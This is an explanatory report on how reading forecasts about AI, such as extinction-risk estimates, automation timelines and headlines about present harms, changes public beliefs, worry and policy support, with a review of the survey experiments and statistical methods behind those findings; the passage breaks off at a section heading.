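# How exposure to forecasts of technological change shapes views on AI and existential risk

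## How forecasts can change beliefs, and how researchers test it

Forecasts of technological change are statements about what a technology will do and, sometimes, when. Many concern artificial intelligence (AI), ranging from cures for most diseases to mass unemployment and the end of humanity. Political scientists, psychologists and economists study whether reading such forecasts changes what people believe, how much they worry and what they want governments to do. This is hard to measure, partly because people choose most of what they read, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to open an article about its dangers.

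Suppose a reader opens Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a short news explainer, in September 2026. If asked that morning, she would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. The article gives figures of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety. It also quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". What she should believe after reading the article is a separate question from how a researcher could find out whether it changed her mind.

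In this report, a forecast is any statement about what will happen, with or without a date or a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts with both. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching people at most jobs.

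Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As Axios points out, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People also differ, often without saying so, on the period their estimate covers and on whether it assumes that someone builds far more capable AI.

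### Five things a forecast might change

Public debate tends to treat several different responses to forecasts as the same. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a harmful outcome. Worry is a feeling that follows the estimate only loosely, so one reader can worry more about a 2% risk than another does about a 20% risk. Priority is how a person ranks a problem against others, and it can stay the same when the estimate rises if the reader thinks war or the cost of living is more pressing. Support for a policy depends on the estimate, on whether the reader expects the policy to work, and on whether they trust the people who would run it. Unlike survey answers, behaviour such as signing a petition or changing career takes time or money.

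A text can therefore change one of these without changing the others. Our reader might go from 2% to 7% and still want the same regulation, because she already favoured it out of concern about job losses or faked videos. Researchers who measure only one outcome can easily miss this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured 19 outcomes across three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, including support for AI policies and whether participants signed a petition. Their first questionnaire asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but they came to suspect that the answers mixed how probable people thought the harm was with how bad they thought it would be. In the later experiments they asked separately about capability, likelihood and impact. Headlines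 about existential risk consistently raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, while the effects on views of its present-day harms varied between experiments.

### Study designs and what each can show

The cleanest evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, then ask them all the same questions and compare the answers. A control group sees either no forecast or a neutral text. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics, earlier worry about AI and everything else, including traits the researchers didn't measure. Any difference in their answers then reflects the effect of the text plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide from a network of governance researchers, explains.

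The choice of control group determines which effects an experiment measures. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so the comparison includes every effect of reading five headlines about AI, even that of being reminded of the subject. If the control group reads a different text about AI, both groups get that reminder, and the difference between them reflects the particular message. A respondent who has just read "20%" may also give a higher figure merely because 20 is fresh in her mind, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring fades quickly, so a second survey some weeks later helps to separate it from a real change of view.

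A survey experiment that finds no effect is harder to interpret than one that finds an effect. According to EGAP, a text may seem to have no effect because it was too weak, respondents skimmed it, or they had already encountered its message before the survey. In the last case, which methodologists call pretreatment, both groups have already absorbed the forecast from the news, so the experiment measures only the effect of reading it again. Effects in a survey may also differ from those in ordinary life. EGAP cites work by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo in Brazil, where information about corruption had very different effects on support for sitting politicians in survey and field experiments in the same setting.

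Critics of survey experiments often raise the demand effect, in which respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. For example, someone who reads five headlines about AI killing everyone and is then asked about that risk might give the answer they think the researcher wants. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random portion of them what the researchers expected. On average, this did not change the results. Even when the researchers paid people to answer in line with the hypothesis, the results shifted in only some of the experiments. A newer review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the likely impact is limited. The blog post *Hey participants in survey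 experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests that respondents may be reading too carelessly to work out what the researcher wants. If so, demand effects are a small problem in online surveys partly because of inattention, which also makes real effects look smaller than they are.

A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions twice, with the forecast in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this design at a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people. Each person is compared with herself, so lasting differences between people don't affect the result. But without a control group, researchers can't tell how the same people would have answered the second time if they had stayed at home. Being asked a question can itself make people think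 about it, and those who fill in the second form may differ from those who leave early. Demand effects are also a more serious worry here. Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring result concerns questionnaires that people complete alone at a screen, and they trace the original concern to cues that participants pick up from researchers in person. People who have just spent an evening on extinction can easily guess what the organisers want to know.

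In repeated polls, researchers ask a fresh sample of the public the same question every few months. These polls cover whole countries and catch slow changes, but they can't identify the cause. If the share of people who fear extinction rises by five percentage points between March and September, the cause may be a widely read forecast, a wave of layoffs, or an accident. Polls also measure only the net change, so if a forecast makes some readers more afraid and others less afraid, those shifts offset each other.

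Correlations between media use and views are the weakest evidence about what causes those views. Suppose that people who regularly read about AI risk put the chance of catastrophe at 15% on average, and everyone else puts it at 5%. The gap could be the same whether the articles raised their readers' estimates or had no effect and attracted people who were already worried. The second case is a selection effect, a difference between readers and non-readers that existed before anyone read the articles. A common source is selective exposure, people's tendency to choose material that suits their existing views or interests. Researchers can adjust for traits such as age, education and party, but not for traits they didn't measure.

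### Reading the results

Most of these studies report their findings as coefficients on rating scales. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, respondents rated AI's capability to cause existential harms from 1 to 5. The coefficient for the existential headlines was 0.28, meaning that people who saw those headlines gave ratings 0.28 points higher on average than people who saw none. That difference is 7% of the scale's four-point range. It would result if 28 in 100 readers moved up one point, or if 7 in 100 moved from 1 to 5, while the rest stayed the same. It can't be converted into a probability, because nobody knows what percentage a respondent has in mind when she ticks a 3.

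To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The result is called a standardised effect size. If the answers above had a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect would be 0.28, and the average reader of the headlines would score higher than about 61% of the control group, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Without this step, comparisons across scales can mislead. In their third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability on two scales, and the coefficient was 0.25 on the scale from 1 to 5 and 0.31 on the scale from 1 to 10. Relative to the length of its scale, the second coefficient is little more than half the first.

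A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the text had no effect. It is not the probability that the text had no effect, and it does not show whether an effect is large enough to matter. Researchers usually treat p-values below 0.05 as significant, but this threshold produces too many false positives when they run many tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If none were true, three or four would still be likely to fall below 0.05 by chance, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 97%. Statisticians therefore raise p-values according to the number of tests. This correction raised the p-value for the coefficient of 0.31 from 0.04 to 0.25, while the coefficient of 0.25 on the shorter scale remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.01. The first result is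 inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both chance and a modest effect.

### How far a reasonable reader should move

Suppose that a study is sound and shows that readers raised their estimates. Whether the forecast informed them or merely frightened them depends on how far they should have moved, and for that there is a rough benchmark. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The reader's 2% is odds of 1:49. Musk's 20% is odds of 1:4. She can take a weighted average of the logarithms of the two:

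new log-odds = (1 − w) × her own log-odds + w × the forecast's log-odds

Here w is the weight she gives the forecast, between 0 and 1. With equal weights, she multiplies 49 by 4 and takes the square root, which gives odds of 1:14, or a probability of about 6.7%. If she trusts the forecast much less and gives it a weight of one-tenth, her odds are roughly 1:38, or about 2.6%.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this method, logarithmic pooling, as suited to people who have judged the same evidence differently. Its main attraction for very small risks is that it preserves more of the difference between them. Under plain averaging of percentages, a reader at 2% and a reader at 0.002% who each give equal weight to a forecast of 20% end up at 11% and 10%, which nearly erases a thousandfold difference.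 *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors plain averaging. A simple argument for it is that if the reader at 2% thinks her own figure and Musk's are equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give her 11%.

Both kinds of average keep her between 2% and 20%, but she could reasonably end up outside that range. If the forecaster has evidence that she lacks, she should add it to her own. Suppose both started at 1%, her evidence doubled the odds, and his independent evidence multiplied them by about 25. The combined evidence would take her to about 34%, well above his forecast of 20%. This is probably rare with p(doom), where most people draw on the same few arguments, but it means that a large shift is not necessarily a bias.

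How much weight do people in fact give to other people's numbers? In the usual laboratory test a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The weight of advice is the distance she moves divided by the distance between the two estimates. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 39%. It rose to 48% when participants had reason to think the advice good. Many of the tasks had checkable answers, such as the distance between two cities, so the figure is only a loose guide to forecasts of extinction. It also runs somewhat high, because researchers usually score a participant who moves away from the advice as zero. Applied to our reader, it gives these results:

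| Weight on the 20% forecast | Averaging log-odds | Averaging percentages |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 6.7% | 11% |
| 39% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| One-tenth | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Readers whose beliefs barely change after seeing a forecast may not trust its source, and with p(doom) they have grounds for that. Lohn argues that a single probability doesn't show how much of it reflects ignorance. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides or almost none on either. He suggests discounting for reliability, so if an analyst considers an expert only 30% reliable, 70% of what the expert says should count as "don't know". Hinton himself describes such figures as gut feeling, which is another reason for doubt.

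Averages across many readers also don't show how individuals responded. If ten readers start at 2% and see a forecast of 20%, their average rises to 3.8% whether all ten move to 3.8% or nine ignore the forecast and one adopts it fully. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice studies and separated participants who ignored the advice, adopted it fully or settled in between. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies more people ignored the advice than compromised, and full adoption was fairly rare.

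## Telling people when AI will arrive

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested, on 2,440 US adults, whether forecasts that AI will arrive sooner make people more worried and more supportive of government help. It seems natural that they would, because the date is the part of an AI forecast that readers can most easily relate to their own lives. A worker who was 40 in 2024 has good reason to think about retraining if AI will take over most jobs by 2030. If that happens in 2060, she will be 76 and probably retired.

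### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang ran their survey in March 2024 and assigned each respondent at random to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text about "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced, experts in every version predicted that progress in machine learning and robotics could let machines take over many kinds of work, including teaching, nursing, software engineering and clerical jobs in law. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group saw no date.

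Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, public money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

The forecast year made little difference. People who read a forecast for 2026 were not significantly more worried than those who read one for 2060, and they were no more supportive of any of the policies. Their estimates of when jobs would disappear barely differed either. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, they found modestly higher concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but the same level of support for the policies.

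According to the press release, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, yet only the 2060 forecast significantly raised that worry. These claims are hard to reconcile. In the paper's abstract, Menon and Zhang report that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern and that the rise appeared when they pooled the groups, so the press release's remark about shorter timelines is probably a loose description of the pooled result.

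The odd finding for 2060 may mean very little. One forecast can have a significant effect and another a non-significant one even when the two effects hardly differ. Suppose each group had about 610 people. The difference between one group and the control group would then have to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant, while the pooled group of 1,830 would need a difference of only 0.09. If the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 each raised worry by 0.08 and the one for 2060 raised it by 0.13, only the 2060 effect would be significant on its own. The pooled effect of about 0.10 would also be significant, and the difference of 0.05 between the 2060 effect and the other two could easily be due to chance. These numbers are invented, but they produce the same pattern of results.

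With 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between groups given different dates, and less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference half that size. Their null result therefore makes it unlikely that an early date has a large effect, but they may have missed a small one.

### Why a nearer date was supposed to matter

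The study draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. According to the theory, people picture distant events in abstract terms and near events in concrete detail. Someone who plans to move house next year thinks about a fresh start, but a week before the move she thinks about boxes and hiring a van. Likewise, job loss in 2060 should seem like a trend in society, while job loss in 2026 should make people think of this year's rent. If concrete threats feel more real, people given the early date should worry more and therefore want more protection.

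The experiment is evidence against this chain of reasoning as a whole, but it can't show which step failed. Readers may never have pictured the 2026 losses in any detail, since a single year in a short text is a weak way to change how someone imagines an event. Or they may have pictured the losses and found them implausible. Psychologists who work with construal level theory have also argued that people pay more attention to feasibility when an event is close. A nurse who tries to imagine a machine taking over her shifts within two years will quickly think of obstacles. She might find the same forecast for 2060 easier to accept, because she has no idea what a hospital will look like then. In that form, the theory could be consistent with the experiment, but it would no longer predict that early dates alarm people.

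### Was 2060 more believable?

Menon and Zhang similarly suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. They did not test this, and surveys of what the public expects only partly support it.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) provides evidence to the contrary. In its 2023 survey of US adults, the median estimate was two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years until both the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. People with these expectations should find a forecast of 2030 more believable than one of 2060. But the medians cover only respondents who expected the milestone in the future, so they leave out the strongest sceptics, who could answer that it would never come. The answers are also hard to interpret because the estimates for AGI and human-level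 AI are three years apart, although researchers often use the two terms to mean much the same thing.

More specific questions produce later dates, and experts' dates for AI in general vary with the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. But the three groups gave nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026. The public's median forecast was that AI would manage three-hour tasks by then, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The public's medians therefore imply that task length would double in about eight months, then take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight.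 Most people probably don't have a timeline in mind that they could compare with a researcher's date.

People do seem to separate what AI will be able to do from what will happen to their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Among Anthropic staff, 91% expected the first and over half expected the second. Menon and Zhang's text was about replacing workers, so the US workers' low expectations for their own jobs fit the idea that readers in 2024 found the near dates hard to believe. But King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 56%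 of the British public agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That survey is from 2026, though, and it is easy for respondents to agree that something "could" happen to junior office workers.

Even if 2060 was the more believable date, it is unclear why it would make readers worry about their own jobs. Anyone over 30 in 2024 will be past 66 by then. A reader who had expected to lose her job within ten years should have felt relieved if she believed the later date. The result makes more sense if readers absorbed the claim that experts expect AI to replace teachers and nurses but paid little attention to the date. All three texts made that claim, which would also explain why Menon and Zhang found a rise in concern when they pooled them.

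### Reassuring evidence about jobs

Other experiments suggest that Americans' beliefs about automation are less "stubborn" than Menon and Zhang say, at least when those beliefs are about the country as a whole. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people in the US and German workforces in February and March 2019. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected it to lower unemployment. One group then read that the latest technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited research on 17 advanced economies in which the use of robots had grown while total hours worked stayed the same. This evidence was about the past, but it is directly relevant to what people should expect.

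The text reduced concern about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 56% of the control group were more worried than the average reader of the text. Readers' concern about their own jobs fell only slightly, and that change could have been due to chance. Another group read that robots shift work from unskilled to skilled workers. This had little effect, probably because about 90% of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally.

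Arntz and her co-authors also checked whether just raising the subject of automation changed people's answers. They asked some respondents about policies before any questions on automation and others afterwards, and found no notable difference. That makes it less likely that the pooled effect in Menon and Zhang's study came from reminding people that automation exists.

On average, the reassuring text did not change support for policies such as redistribution or help for the unemployed. But reactions differed according to whether respondents had said before the experiment that technology would make human work more or less valuable. After reading the text, optimists wanted less government intervention and people with neutral views wanted slightly more. Pessimists became less concerned about unemployment but did not change their policy views. To explain the neutral group's reaction, Arntz and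 colleagues tentatively suggest that people who expect mass unemployment may see government programmes as hopeless, and may start to support them once the problem looks manageable. If so, a frightening forecast could reduce support for a policy among some readers while raising it among others. Menon and Zhang's flat averages might hide similar differences.

It is unclear how long the effect lasted. Four weeks later, about three-quarters of the US respondents answered a short second survey. Their concern had not returned to its earlier level, but the control group may have encountered similar information in the meantime, so the comparison was inconclusive.

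### Telling workers about their own occupation

Zhang had already found that people could learn about automation without changing their politics. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which she showed people evidence that automation was a far greater threat to American jobs than immigration or trade. Their opposition to immigration and trade stayed the same. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her as saying that greater awareness also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

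A forecast about a reader's own occupation might be harder to dismiss. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 US workers and jobseekers in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About half the sample then saw a figure for their occupation next to their guess, in red if the figure was higher and green if it was lower.

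The figure was the average fear that workers in similar jobs had expressed in an earlier survey, rather than a true forecast of job losses. Golin and Rauh told some people that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, and told others that it reflected the opinion of "people like you". The stated source made no clear difference. This is a further reason to doubt that credibility explains the 2060 result, although respecting a source is different from finding a date plausible.

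The size of the surprise mattered more. Workers who saw a risk at least 50 percentage points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate about four percentage points higher than the control group did, and were about nine percentage points more likely to say they would join a union. The information did not make workers more willing to retrain or change occupation. Seeing a risk below their guess had no matching effect on their views about tax or unions, though seeing one far below it reduced support for government spending on retraining and on the poor. Such large surprises were uncommon because the figures were, on average, close to people's own guesses.

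The study also shows that the correlation between fear of automation and preferred tax rates greatly overstates the effect of fear. In the control group, workers with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted about a third, a gap of more than 18 points. In the experiment, showing workers a figure 100 points above their own guess raised the rate they wanted by only 1.9 points. Workers presumably did not accept the figure in full, but even if they moved 39% of the way, as the average participant did in the advice studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, going from no fear to certainty would raise the rate by about five points. Most of the gap must come from other differences between frightened and unfrightened workers, such as income and education.

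### When the forecast comes from a politician

Most people hear about AI and jobs in arguments that often propose a remedy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested forecasts of this kind on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Respondents read three paragraphs from an invented politician, except for a control group, which read nothing. The optimistic politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one forecast fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so careless reading is less likely to explain weak effects than in most online surveys.

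In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject. The statements changed the answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
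| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic forecast therefore made people more likely to want action in general, but no more willing to sign a demand for it. Wanting action also did not correspond closely to supporting particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. This may help explain why Menon and Zhang found no effect on support for policies. They asked about specific measures such as basic income, and a reader can become more convinced that action is needed without coming to favor any of the measures listed. Their texts also contained no promises, so readers had no reason to connect the forecast with a remedy.

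Respondents changed their views most when a statement contradicted what they already thought. Most of the rise in concern about job losses after the pessimistic statement came from optimists, and all of the fall after the optimistic statement came from pessimists. The two groups' views ended up closer together. None of the statements significantly changed how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs within five years. As in the German and American study, respondents revised their expectations for the country more readily than their expectations for themselves.

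Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's full original effect, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. Between the surveys, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and the German government collapsed, and news that big may have outweighed any remaining effect of reading three paragraphs about AI.

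### What the experiments leave open

All of these studies concern jobs, so their findings may not apply to how people respond to predicted dates for human extinction. Most adults know someone who has lost a job, and many already have firm opinions about taxes, unions and welfare, which can limit a forecast's influence. Few people have thought as much about extinction, so a date might affect their views more, or they might dismiss the whole idea.

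The texts were also short, and people read them only once. Someone who spends an hour with a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, which imagines events month by month, is much more likely to picture a near date concretely. If construal level theory is right about the importance of detail, Menon and Zhang's texts contained too little of it to test the theory fairly.

Public opinion has also changed since they ran their survey. Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* reports on Pew Research Center polls in which the share of US adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. As with any repeated poll, the cause of the change is uncertain.

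The workers who feel most threatened have also changed. In Golin and Rauh's 2022 survey, those without a high-school diploma put their risk of losing a job to automation at 56% on average, compared with 32% among college graduates. Food preparation workers were the most afraid of any occupational group. By 2026 the order had reversed. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The two surveys asked different questions, so the percentages aren't comparable, but wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. A text about AI replacing software engineers may have been news to a software engineer in March 2024, but she would learn little from it today.

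## Headlines and campaign messages about extinction, present harms and benefits

Most people come across forecasts of human extinction as headlines, alongside headlines about lost jobs, faked videos and new medical tests. Since 2023, critics of these warnings have argued that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in *Scientific American*, and a *Nature* editorial made it too. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "ghost story" that diverts attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted to stop speculative predictions from crowding out nearer problems, so the complaint doesn't come only from opponents of the big technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi call this claim the distraction hypothesis,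 and their experiments are the most direct test of it.

### What extinction headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in February, May and June 2024, with different participants each time. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that tone and political slant would not affect the results. One group read five headlines about existential risk, a second read five about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. All 3,000 participants in February and all 4,800 in June were American, while half of the 3,000 in May were British.

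The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the scale from 1 to 5, while the result on the scale from 1 to 10 was inconclusive. These ratings are harder to interpret because the question covered both what AI will do and what it could do. A reader who accepts that AI could help someone design a deadly virus may give a higher rating without changing her estimate of the probability of extinction, because she remains confident that governments would prevent an attack. Another reader may choose a high number because the outcome would be so terrible. The separate questions about impact and about likelihood within ten years avoid these problems, but the effects on views of existential risk that Hoes and Gilardi report in the article all concern capability. Five headlines can evidently make AI seem more dangerous, but these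 figures don't show how much they change anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

The ratings also don't measure worry. The University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. In June, respondents rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but gave both about the same rating for impact, which is odd if the existential harms include the end of humanity. The scale may explain this, since someone who gives mass job losses an 8 can't give extinction more than a 10.

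The distraction hypothesis depends on how the existential headlines affected views of immediate harms:

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
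| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the one from February is clearly different from zero. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which is what the critics predict. Narrowly missing the conventional threshold for statistical significance is a poor reason to dismiss that fall, but it did not recur in June. The two impact estimates average to a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale's range, and the reported p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points either way. The British participants may have responded differently from the Americans. The format may also have mattered, because people rated one statement about immediate harms in May and several in June.

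The May results also show how a question that combines likelihood and impact can hide changes in both. Suppose a reader rates both the likelihood and the impact of job losses at 7, and her overall concern is the product of the two, 49. The average changes in May would raise her likelihood rating to 7.36 and lower her impact rating to 6.58. The product would be about 48, so the combined question would show almost no change.

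### The distraction hypothesis, premise by premise

The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Warnings about extinction attract a great deal of attention.
2. People and institutions have limited attention, so the warnings take some of it from AI's present harms.
3. As a result, people see the present harms as less serious or less urgent.
4. Governments, companies and charities then do less about them.

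Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people take present harms less seriously, and it seems not to. On the 1-to-5 scale for capability, the June data are compatible with a rise of about 0.02 to 0.22 points, so a fall on that measure is unlikely. In the press release, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

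However, the study doesn't test how stories compete for space. The reported effects come from comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction usually replaces another story. If the other story was about biased hiring software, readers miss what they would have learned from it. The useful comparison for an editor is between the group that read about existential risk and the group that read about immediate harms. The rating scales also don't force people to choose between harms, because anyone can give every harm a 9.

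Institutions do have to choose which risks to work on. A legislator who worries equally about faked videos and extinction may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

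The events of 2023, when the warnings first became prominent, are mixed evidence on whether they divert attention and resources from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who had said that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the organisation $570,000 over five years. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what the order, the grant or the agenda would have looked like without the warnings.

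Some critics believe that, whatever the public thinks, warnings about extinction distract from present harms by increasing hype about AI and investment in it, and by giving technology executives a more prominent part in the debate. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) set out this argument in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. For each supposed effect, the philosophers ask whether the warnings caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

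Swoboda and colleagues explain the investment more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the resulting race to develop AI then made people worry about extinction. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, and could even draw attention to them. Swoboda and colleagues concede more about executives, who could well distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. But companies also have a commercial reason to take those harms seriously, since a chatbot that insults customers damages the brand today. These objections show that the argument is incomplete, but not that its conclusion is false. To settle whether it is, someone would have to compare how similar legislatures or foundations behaved with and without much exposure to the warnings.

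### Articles about AI's benefits

Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no coefficients for the positive headlines, but other researchers have measured the effects of good news about AI. In May 2024, one team gave about 3,000 US adults a one-sentence definition of AI. Some of them then read a mock news article of just over 400 words, which was either positive or negative. The positive article described better diagnoses, more efficient work and personalised teaching. The negative one covered the same subjects and warned of surveillance, errors and students who never learn to write.

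On a seven-point scale, the positive article made readers 0.40 points more optimistic about AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, while the negative article made them 0.80 points more pessimistic. The positive article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the negative article reduced it by 0.67. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive article did not reduce it.

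The negative article may have had twice the effect of the positive one because it was better written or closer to what people had heard elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that bad news is twice as powerful as good news. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This didn't affect the control group, which had no article to read. It had 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other groups. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers removed about a third of each article's readers. Those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the average member of the control group, and that difference may explain part of the effects.

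Message length probably matters too. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested single sentences paired with pictures. Support for AI development was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and still 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity".

A positive message about a particular policy can reduce support for regulation. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), 2,142 US adults saw either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology, and the negative account did the reverse. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The stated source also mattered little in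 Golin and Rauh's experiment.

The appeal of optimistic messages may not last, though. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a project with the Minderoo Foundation, YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults and the researchers held five focus groups. Messages that offered a hopeful vision without saying who would deliver it, or how, did well at first but then, according to Diffusion, "collapsed on reflection" and divided people along party lines. Researchers could easily miss this in an experiment that measures views right after people read an article.

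### Message tests by campaigners

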